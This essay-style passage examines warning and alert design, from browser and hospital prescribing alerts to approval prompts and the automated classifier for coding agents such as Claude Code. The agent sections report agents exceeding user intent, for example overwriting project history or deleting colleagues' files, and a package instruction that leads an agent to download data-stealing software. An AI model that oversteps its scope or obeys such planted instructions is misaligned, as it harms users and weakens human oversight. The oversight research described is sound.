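People who misunderstand a warning can also take the wrong precautions. Felt and colleagues quote a person in an earlier study who said of a connection warning, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". A Mac offers no protection against someone intercepting the connection, though the reasoning might hold for a virus. An operator who takes "planted instruction" to mean a virus might scan the computer, find nothing and let the agent continue.

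Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox redesign with the same two goals, comprehension and adherence, and reports success. The new message uses plainer language and has a paragraph titled "What can you do about it?" Because the heading and body text are both new, the result can't show which words helped.

### An override isn't always a mistake

Hospital prescribing software alerts clinicians when a drug may be dangerous for a patient, for instance because of an allergy or another drug. Clinicians can override the alert and go ahead anyway. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists, physicians and other reviewers checked patients' records against clinical guidelines and judged between 29.4% and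 100% of the overrides appropriate.

The two rates have little to do with each other. Poly and colleagues include these results from a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 62 |
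| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 686 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 530 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 51 |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were reasonable and most of the kidney overrides were not. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two types of alert alike, but it should probably show fewer allergy alerts and find out why clinicians dismiss the kidney alerts.

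Physicians sometimes follow an alert's advice even when they override it. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If those physicians did as they said, most of the overridden alerts were useful, even though the software logged them as failures. But a hurried physician may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest, so the hospital would have to check whether the monitoring took place.

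High override rates are also to be expected when most alerts are needless. At the hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of all the alerts, so correcting a single rule could have spared prescribers thousands of interruptions. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022), only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

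Alert fatigue is a decline in response over time, so a single override rate can't measure it. The rate also doesn't show which alerts people dismissed. Suppose one operator at the refund shop dismisses a day's 500 false alerts and acts on the 9 true ones. Another acts on the first 9 alerts and dismisses the other 500 unread, probably missing every harmful refund. Both have an override rate of 98%. To tell them apart, the shop must find out which alerts were true and track how operators respond to the true ones over time. Approval rates in coding agents have the same limitation.

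Alert fatigue can still occur. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alerts can get clinicians into the habit of overriding alerts, so that they also miss the ones that could prevent harm.

### Severity tiers that change what people can do

Hospitals can make dangerous interactions stand out by sorting alerts into tiers of severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One displayed alerts differently by severity, and the other did not. Over a year, the hospitals generated 71,350 alerts:

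| Alerts | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The hospital with tiers used hard stops for the most severe interactions, so its software refused the order, and the 100% is not evidence that the alerts persuaded clinicians. The moderately severe alerts allow a fairer comparison, and clinicians accepted almost three times as many of them at the hospital with tiers. A slide from a later talk, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that clinicians there had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That is plausible, but the two hospitals had different staff and patients, and Paterno and colleagues did not assign the tiers at random.

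One American hospital replaced prescribing software that had hard stops, which block an order, and showed low-priority alerts without interrupting clinicians. The new system interrupted them for alerts in every tier and distinguished the tiers only by colour, icon and label. Interruptions from drug interaction alerts increased about sixfold, and acceptance of medium-severity alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance also fell when comparing alerts for the same pairs of drugs, so the increase in trivial alerts can't fully explain the drop.

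The hospital later switched off the least severe tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%. This is better evidence of fatigue than an override rate, because it shows how clinicians' responses changed when the number of alerts fell. The effect was small, though, and clinicians still overrode almost nine in ten of the most severe alerts.

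A severity label therefore seems to do little unless the software also behaves differently at each level. The refund shop could block a second refund on a fully refunded order, interrupt the operator about a refund larger than the order, and list an unusual but small refund on a page for later review. Operators would then learn to take interruptions seriously, even if they never learned the difference between "warning" and "caution".

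### Trials that changed the words, the buttons or the number of alerts

In trials at a New York hospital system, new wording had no measurable effect. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert that reminded nurses to order flu vaccines. Nurses accepted it only 2% of the time, and many wrongly believed they needed a doctor's signature. The researchers added a statement that none was needed and randomly assigned about 4,000 patients to the old or new text. The alert appeared 23.6 times per patient per day with the old text and 23.1 times with the new one, a difference well within chance. The same nurses probably saw both versions, which could have hidden some of the effect.

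The researchers then found that nurses who clicked "dismiss" did not realise the alert would return the next time they saved their notes. When the hospital removed that button, the alert appeared 8.4 times per patient per day. After the hospital also stopped showing it in unsuitable units and let nurses postpone it for a stated reason, the figure fell to 7.3. These later changes were not randomised, but a drop of two-thirds is hard to attribute to anything else. The share of patients who met the vaccination requirement at discharge stayed about the same, at 90.8% during the text trial and 89.0% with the final version.

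Nurses had wrongly taken "dismiss" to mean they were finished with the alert. A label such as "Remind me at my next entry" might have corrected the misunderstanding without removing the button, but nobody tested it.

Austrian and colleagues also tested three versions of an alert about helping patients stop smoking, which mentioned either the payment doctors could claim, the quality of care, or the institution's policy. Neither the choice of argument nor added pictures significantly changed how often doctors acted, but the estimates were imprecise. The odds of acceptance with the payment message could have been anywhere from about half as high to two-thirds higher than with the policy message. The trial also had no group that kept the original text.

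Even an alert that changes what clinicians do may not help patients. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to a pop-up alert or usual care. The alert warned clinicians of a sudden drop in the patient's kidney function and offered a set of tests. Clinicians recorded the condition more often for patients with the alert (70.0% against 63.0%) and ordered slightly more fluids for them. But 21.3% of these patients died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without the alert.

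At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with the alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without it. Wilson and colleagues grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the results, so chance may have contributed. The changes in care they measured did not explain the deaths. They had warned that an alert for a condition without a proven treatment might prompt unnecessary or harmful actions.

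Later research mostly confirms that these kidney alerts do not save lives. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a set of recommended treatments in 2,208 patients. The combination again changed care without improving outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no reduction in deaths, although fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse.

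More specific alerts have had somewhat better results. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, focused on patients who were taking drugs that could damage their kidneys further. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, however. An alert that points to a drug gives the clinician a specific action to take, whereas one that reads only "acute kidney injury" leaves the clinician to work out what to do.

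Limiting alerts to serious hazards has helped in at least one large trial. In random order, nine Dutch intensive care units introduced a system that raised alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Patients then received 12% fewer of these combinations (95% interval 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the average combines the effect of removing needless alerts in those five with the effect of introducing useful alerts in the other four.

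### From browsers and hospital wards to AI agents

Most Chrome users in the redesign study saw at most one connection warning a month. The refund shop's operator receives 509 alerts a day, so the new warning's lasting success is weak evidence of how the operator would respond after months on the job. Clinicians are a closer match because they see many alerts while busy with other work and often have information that the software lacks. But a clinician is already thinking about the patient and the drug when a prescribing alert appears, whereas an operator with twenty agents has to leave one task and work out the context of another. The operator may therefore need a longer alert than a prescriber does.

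Browser and prescribing alerts also cover hazards that experts identified in advance. An expired certificate or a pair of interacting drugs is the same hazard each time, so researchers can show one text thousands of times and reviewers can judge the responses against a guideline. An agent can cause harm in ways that nobody has listed, and the exact text of an alert about that harm may appear only once. A team can still test a template, for instance by comparing refund alerts that show the order total with refund alerts that don't, but it would first have to define which refunds count as harmful.

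Browser warnings and agent alerts differ most in what happens by default. A browser halts the connection until the user decides, and leaving the website usually does little harm. Designers can therefore make one button bright blue and be fairly confident that it is the safe one. An agent may carry on while its alert waits, in which case ignoring the alert has the same effect as approving the action. Clinical AI could work this way too. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) used two mock-ups of an alert about a patient's fluids. One had "Accept" and "Reject" buttons. In the other, the software had already changed the order, which the clinician would have to cancel by hand.

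Sometimes an agent's interface has no safe default. If an agent is halfway through moving customer records to a new database, stopping it may leave some customers missing from both databases. A bright "Stop" button would steer the operator towards a choice that could do as much damage as continuing. The alert should state both outcomes, for example: "Agent 3 has moved 400 of 1,000 records. If you stop now, those 400 customers can't log in until someone restores them. If you continue, the new database may keep the wrong addresses."

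## Usage data and surveys on approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, provide direct field data on how people oversee AI agents. Developers may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day, often during other work, and the software can log every answer. Anthropic published such data for its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026.

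### High approval rates and broad permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them. An earlier Anthropic post from the same year, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93%, so the share of denied requests fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the company may have counted differently.

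Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be right, but an approval rate alone can't prove it, just as a hospital's alert override rate can't. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves 97% of requests denies at least 29 harmless ones per thousand.

Users' settings are better evidence that they want to make fewer decisions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a request for approval. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that allowed, for example, any Python program, which can do almost as much. About 62% had at some point turned requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off.

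These rules also affect the 97% approval rate, because an action that a rule allows never produces a request. As with Firefox and Chrome, the log counts only the requests that the software displayed. Broad rules remove many harmless requests but also some of the most dangerous ones, so they could raise or lower the approval rate.

### A dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

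Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which an AI model decides whether to allow or block an action. The published totals imply these counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

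The testers paid some attention to what they were approving. Real users deny about 3% of requests, so if the testers denied ordinary requests at a similar rate, they denied the dangerous command four or five times as often. They still approved it more than six times out of seven.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic did not vary the wording of the requests, so the test can't show whether clearer wording would have helped. Hossain and colleagues found that fuller requests helped people catch unsafe actions, but half of the actions in their experiment were unsafe. Nobody has combined the two designs by hiding one dangerous action among dozens of harmless ones and varying how the request describes it.

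The paid testers also had no stake in the code, so they had less reason to read the prompts than a developer who might lose a week of work. Participants in an earlier browser study said they ignored warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory. On the other hand, people may take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

The drop from 17% to 5% looks like alert fatigue, but it could also reflect a difference in who saw the dangerous command late. People who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so they may have made up more of that group. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the command.

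The test also didn't measure false alarms, so a tester who denied every request would have scored 100%, as would a classifier that blocked everything. Anthropic's earlier post gives some data on false alarms. An earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff.

Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which guards against miscounting, but the choice of commands could still have favored the classifier. These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often a developer would catch a dangerous command on a real project, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

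The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model rate how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

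Anthropic didn't assign users to either mode at random, so people who approved actions by hand may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the software flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison can't show which mode is safer.

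### Why plans draw more rejections

Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. The difference between plans and single actions could come from their wording, frequency, or content.

Wording may help, because a plan describes the work in sentences, while an approval request often shows only a command. Anthropic's data can't isolate the effect of wording, because no user saw the same proposal in both forms.

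Rarity probably matters too, since a user might see one plan before an hour of work and fifty requests during it. But frequency within a session can't be the whole explanation, because the testers blocked only about 17% of plainly dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few requests. They may, however, have brought the habit of clicking "allow" from their own jobs.

The content of plans has the most support. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. A developer can spot the first two problems in a plan before the agent acts. Plans also arrive when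 many people want to be consulted. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, 11 of whom preferred an agent to check in at key milestones.

If content is the main cause, the 39% rejection rate for plans is weak evidence about safety. An operator may reject a plan only to say "use the existing function instead", and one who is good at correcting an agent's approach could still approve a command that deletes the wrong folder. It would also be a mistake to expect operators to reject four in ten requests if each were rewritten as a small plan, because most single actions are fine.

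### What developers report about their habits

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about approval requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. Some look at one part of the message, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%). If a request's title is "Run command" and the danger is in the details below, people who read only the title will miss it.

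Attention depends on the action and the setting:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. | 77% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully. | 64% |
| They are less likely to approve an action that doesn't fit the task. | 67% |
| They are more likely to approve when the agent works in an isolated environment. | 82% |
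| They have become less careful over time. | 34% |

These habits are sensible, but they depend on the reader being able to tell from the request what kind of action it is. A reader can't give a deletion extra attention if it is inside a script with a harmless name. A request could state the kind of action first, for example "Deletes 14 files outside the project folder", and put the command underneath.

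The survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November, asked more directly about approving without close review. About 64% of developers said they often did so for at least one of seven types of action. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were almost as likely to do so as the rest (61% compared with 67%). Developers can examine code after it is written, but to judge an approval request they have to predict the effects of an action that hasn't happened yet, and some of those effects never show up in the code.

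Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps those who know the risks rely on watching the agent instead, but the survey can't establish this. A general reminder such as "AI agents can make mistakes" is unlikely to add much for people who already know it.

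Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve privileged commands and changes to live systems without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that such comparisons give people something concrete to check, and propose that approval requests show which files an action will change. They present this as a hypothesis because these developers may be more careful about everything.

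Both surveys rely on self-reports. In one, 48% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers blocked a dangerous request. These were different people in different conditions, but the contrast is a reason to treat the 48% as an upper estimate. Approving without close review can be reasonable when the action is familiar. Wu and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had already set rules that removed routine requests.

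### What "deny" and "allow" mean to the person clicking

The October interviews also showed that a refusal can be ambiguous. One participant refused several requests while an agent was fixing a fault. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the participant couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. The researchers distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding any solution that needs the password. With a single "Deny" button, operators can't indicate which they mean. Separate buttons labelled "Not this way" and "Don't do this at all" would be clearer, though nobody has tested them.

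Clicks on "Allow" can mislead software in a similar way. *Hedwig* describes a coding agent of the same name that learns from a developer's past approvals when to stop asking. But interview participants described approving requests because they were tired, had seen the same one many times or had a deadline. One described the pressure to stop reading as "every 10 seconds I have to click something". An agent that counts those approvals as signs of trust will ask less often when the developer has stopped reading.

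### Agents that seldom ask what the user meant

An approval request concerns an action the agent has already chosen. Agents can also ask a question before choosing, but they rarely do. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user message and the agent's response. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of the turns.

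Asking a question wouldn't have prevented every objection, since many were about plain failures. A language model also classified the objections, and the sample consists of early adopters working on public code. The 3% is well below the rate Anthropic had reported for its own users. Still, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

Automated permission checks can also fail when nobody has asked the user what the agent may do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files from a series of experiments. The user didn't say whose files the agent could delete, but the benchmark's answer key allowed only the user's own. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted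 scope and blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within it. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished the two kinds of action, was about 0.24, barely better than guessing. Its decisions also varied between repetitions, with 10 wrong approvals in one and 16 in another.

Most of these mistakes occurred because the rules were unstated. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its needless blocks from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

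The researchers derived the sentence from the answer key, so a real user's version would probably be less complete. But users have this kind of information, and classifiers don't. An agent could get it by asking one question at the start, such as "Should I delete only your files, or everyone's?" Answering it would take less of the user's attention than reviewing twenty requests to delete individual files, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

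### How the automated check decides, and what it misses

Anthropic let the classifier see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In the version described in the earlier post, a fast first stage erred towards blocking and stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked the actions the first had flagged, which cut that rate to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through.

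On 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, the classifier's two stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

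The 89% from the planted test is compatible with the poor results Yang and colleagues found. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier probably needed little knowledge of what the user wanted. Deleting a colleague's files is harmful only because it crosses a limit the user had in mind but didn't state.

### Automate the decision or support the person

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A classifier now makes most of the decisions that used to trigger approval requests. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes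 changes to live systems themselves.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs, and that current products make this worse. They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. They want designers to treat the overseer's attention as a requirement as important as the agent's capabilities.

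Their proposals cover both interface design and working conditions. An interface could have people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, group related actions into one review, or show the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. They could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers still read what they approve.

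Anthropic's strongest point is that people blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that the test used the conditions they criticise, a stream of similar requests with no help in judging them. The low rate would then show that the requests are bad, and would be weak evidence of what a well-supported person could do. The fall in the blocking rate during sessions fits their account, but breaks that restored every tester to the early-session level would have raised the overall rate only to about 17%. Their case therefore depends on better and fewer requests, and they cite no trial in which their whole programme led people to catch more dangerous actions by agents.

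The strongest point against Anthropic is the 11% that the classifier allowed. Auto mode shows no approval request for those actions, so a person can't stop them at a prompt and gets less practice at noticing them. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval fails but stresses the actions the classifier allows. In one of his examples, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download a helper program before running tests, and the helper then steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any classifier could catch this, asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

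In Anthropic's test, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, 11% of the total, and testers blocked 6 of those 116. Asking a person about everything the classifier allowed would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, while bringing back nearly all the approval requests. If a team's agents attempted one dangerous command a week, then at the rates in the test the classifier would let through about six a year, and the testers would let through about 45.

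That answer is weaker for actions whose danger depends on what the user wants. The testers had no project of their own and so no private knowledge to contribute. A developer who knows that the files belong to a colleague can catch an error that the classifier cannot detect, provided the request names the owner.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement for matters that don't need judgement, and Anthropic concedes in its earlier post that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. They differ on what happens to the decisions that remain with people. Automation would solve both problems if a shorter queue were enough to restore attention.

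Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of approval requests isn't enough. Participants were no stricter about actions that went beyond the task when a model had screened out some of the harmless requests. Fewer requests might still help over a full working day, which causes more fatigue than Yan's short session.

The refund shop could tell each agent the limits of its task in advance, and send the operator only the cases that depend on information the software can't access. It should also word the automated check's messages carefully, because an operator who sees an action marked "Approved" in the log may assume that a colleague looked at it. "Automated check found no rule broken, no person has reviewed this" is longer, but it gives the operator a reason to open the case.

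## How alert wording is tested before and after release

A team that wanted to use the refund shop's rewritten messages would begin with tests that take less work than a simulator trial, since these are enough to show whether people misunderstand the word "matched".

### Comprehension checks

In a comprehension check, people read one alert and explain in their own words what happened, what is unknown, and what they should do. Multiple-choice answers are quicker to score, but they suggest ideas that readers might not have had, and lucky guesses raise the score.

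The team should write down the acceptable answers in advance, along with the most harmful over-readings. An operator who answers "I don't know" will probably open the case, while one who answers "all paid and checked" won't, so the two mistakes shouldn't count the same. For the status line "25 requested, 24 paid, 21 matched", the scoring sheet could look like this:

| Question | Acceptable answer | Over-reading |
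|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent requested 25 refunds and the bank paid 24. | All 25 customers have their money. |
| What is unknown? | Whether the other three amounts are right, and whether the shop owed any of the money | Nothing |
| What should you do? | Nothing yet. The refused payment has its own alert. | Mark all 25 refunds as correct. |

The readers should be operators or people about to become operators. The engineers who built the order monitor already know what "matched" covers.

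A team has to measure understanding and decisions separately, because a good comprehension score doesn't guarantee good decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment on approval requests, participants answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly with the plain prompt, 76.7% with the chronological log and 81.7% with the consequence view. Yet people with the consequence view approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. People can also make safe decisions without much understanding, as when Chrome users obeyed a redesigned warning that they barely understood.

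### Think-aloud sessions

In a think-aloud session, an operator describes their thoughts while working through realistic tasks. This can reveal why someone misreads an alert, which a score can't. The nurses who clicked "dismiss" on a vaccination alert thought they had finished with it, and think-aloud sessions with a few of them might have revealed this before the hospital released the alert.

Eight sessions are enough to find common misunderstandings. If a quarter of operators misread a label, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight misreads it (1 − 0.75⁸). If only one operator in twenty misreads it, the chance falls to 34%. Timings from these sessions aren't useful, because talking slows people down and may make them more careful than usual.

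### The same facts in each version

Once the obvious misreadings are gone, the team can randomly assign people to two versions of an alert and compare their decisions. Both versions should contain the same facts. If the new one adds the order total and also has a clearer layout, the team can't tell which change helped. Hossain and colleagues kept the facts the same in the log and the consequence view for this reason.

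The team should also choose its main measure before it sees the results. If the versions are equally good and the team checks twelve unrelated measures at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. Hossain and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory because they did not register them in advance.

### Measures that need a partner

Some measures, such as the unsafe approval rate, are misleading on their own. An operator who denies every request approves nothing unsafe but also blocks all legitimate work, so the unsafe approval rate should be reported with the legitimate approval rate.

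Testers need to measure accuracy as well as speed, and a single figure that combines the two can hide unsafe approvals. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the plain prompt made roughly 2.5 correct decisions a minute, compared with 1.5 for the consequence view, yet they approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

Stated confidence needs a comparison with the outcome. The Brier score does this for each decision by taking the difference between the stated confidence, *f*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. It then squares the differences and averages them:

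Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A lower score is better, and someone who always claims 50% confidence scores 0.25. Suppose three operators each make ten decisions and get eight right:

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | (8 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95²) / 10 | 0.18 |
| 80% every time | (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 | 0.16 |
| 90% when right, 60% when wrong | (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.08 |

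An operator who states 80% confidence in each of ten decisions and gets eight right is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which two are doubtful. An operator who can identify those two, and states lower confidence in them, gets a much better score.

The Brier score also improves when people make fewer mistakes. It was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the consequence view, a difference of 0.021. But people who always stated their group's actual success rate (77.5% and 80.8%) would have scored 0.174 and 0.155, a difference of 0.019. Higher accuracy alone would therefore produce nearly all of the improvement, and there is little sign that people became better at judging their own decisions. A team that reports a Brier score should report accuracy with it.

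### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the team wants to find out whether a new version really lowers unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, the rates that Hossain and colleagues found for the log and the consequence view. It tests at the 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent decisions needed for each version is:

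n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, n is about 460.

Decisions by the same person are correlated, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless throughout. If each person judges *m* unsafe requests and the correlation between any two of that person's decisions is ρ, the team has to multiply the required number of decisions, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six unsafe requests per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5. The team then needs 690 decisions, or 115 people, for each version.

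| Unsafe requests per person | Correlation | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 77 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 115 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 192 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 81 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 53 |

Adding requests per person reduces the number of people a wording test needs, but each added request helps less. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.1, the test needs at least 46 people per version, however many requests each person sees. A session full of unsafe requests also differs greatly from an operator's ordinary day.

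By the same formulas, the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, with 20 people per version, had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of this size. The true difference could also be smaller than the one they observed, and detecting a difference half as large would require more than four times as many people.

Measuring the effect on legitimate requests may require a larger study than measuring the effect on unsafe ones. If the true approval rate for legitimate requests is 87.5% with both versions, the team would need about 172 people per version, each reviewing six legitimate requests, to rule out a drop of more than five percentage points. A team that recruits only 115 could show that the new wording stops more unsafe payments and still not know whether it holds up too many legitimate ones.

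### A simulator trial with trained operators

A short online task leaves out the rest of the operator's job. Before accepting a new control room, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects trained crews to run it in a simulator. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the NRC's criteria and calls this trial integrated system validation, because it tests the equipment, software, procedures and people together. The trial takes place after the designers have checked that operators have the information they need and that the displays follow design guidelines such as those in NUREG-0700.

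The NRC wants scenarios that cover the range of conditions operators could meet, including failures of the alarms and displays themselves. Designers shouldn't favour scenarios that are easy to run, follow the textbook or are likely to end well. Several of the criteria would carry over to the refund shop:

| NRC criterion | Possible scenario at the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Loss of alarms or displays | Agent 7's status stops updating while its payments continue. |
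| A sudden rise in signals after a quiet period | Nothing happens for 40 minutes, then a bank failure causes 15 alerts in five minutes. |
| Fatigue | The trial covers the last two hours of a late shift. |
| A problem that no procedure fully covers | Two agents refund the same purchase under different order numbers. |
| Situations designed to cause errors | Two customers with almost the same name ask for refunds. |

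Participants should be licensed operators rather than engineers or trainers, and should reflect the range of age and experience among the people who will do the job. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for good performance. Participants train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The people who run the trial must never have worked on the design, and they follow a script, since even a subtle cue can steer a participant towards the right answer.

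The simulator should include displays that the test scenarios don't require, because neighbouring displays can affect how operators use the ones under test. Information should also arrive with the same delays as in the real plant. For the refund shop, that means twenty simulated agents, a realistic stream of routine messages and a bank that takes several minutes to respond.

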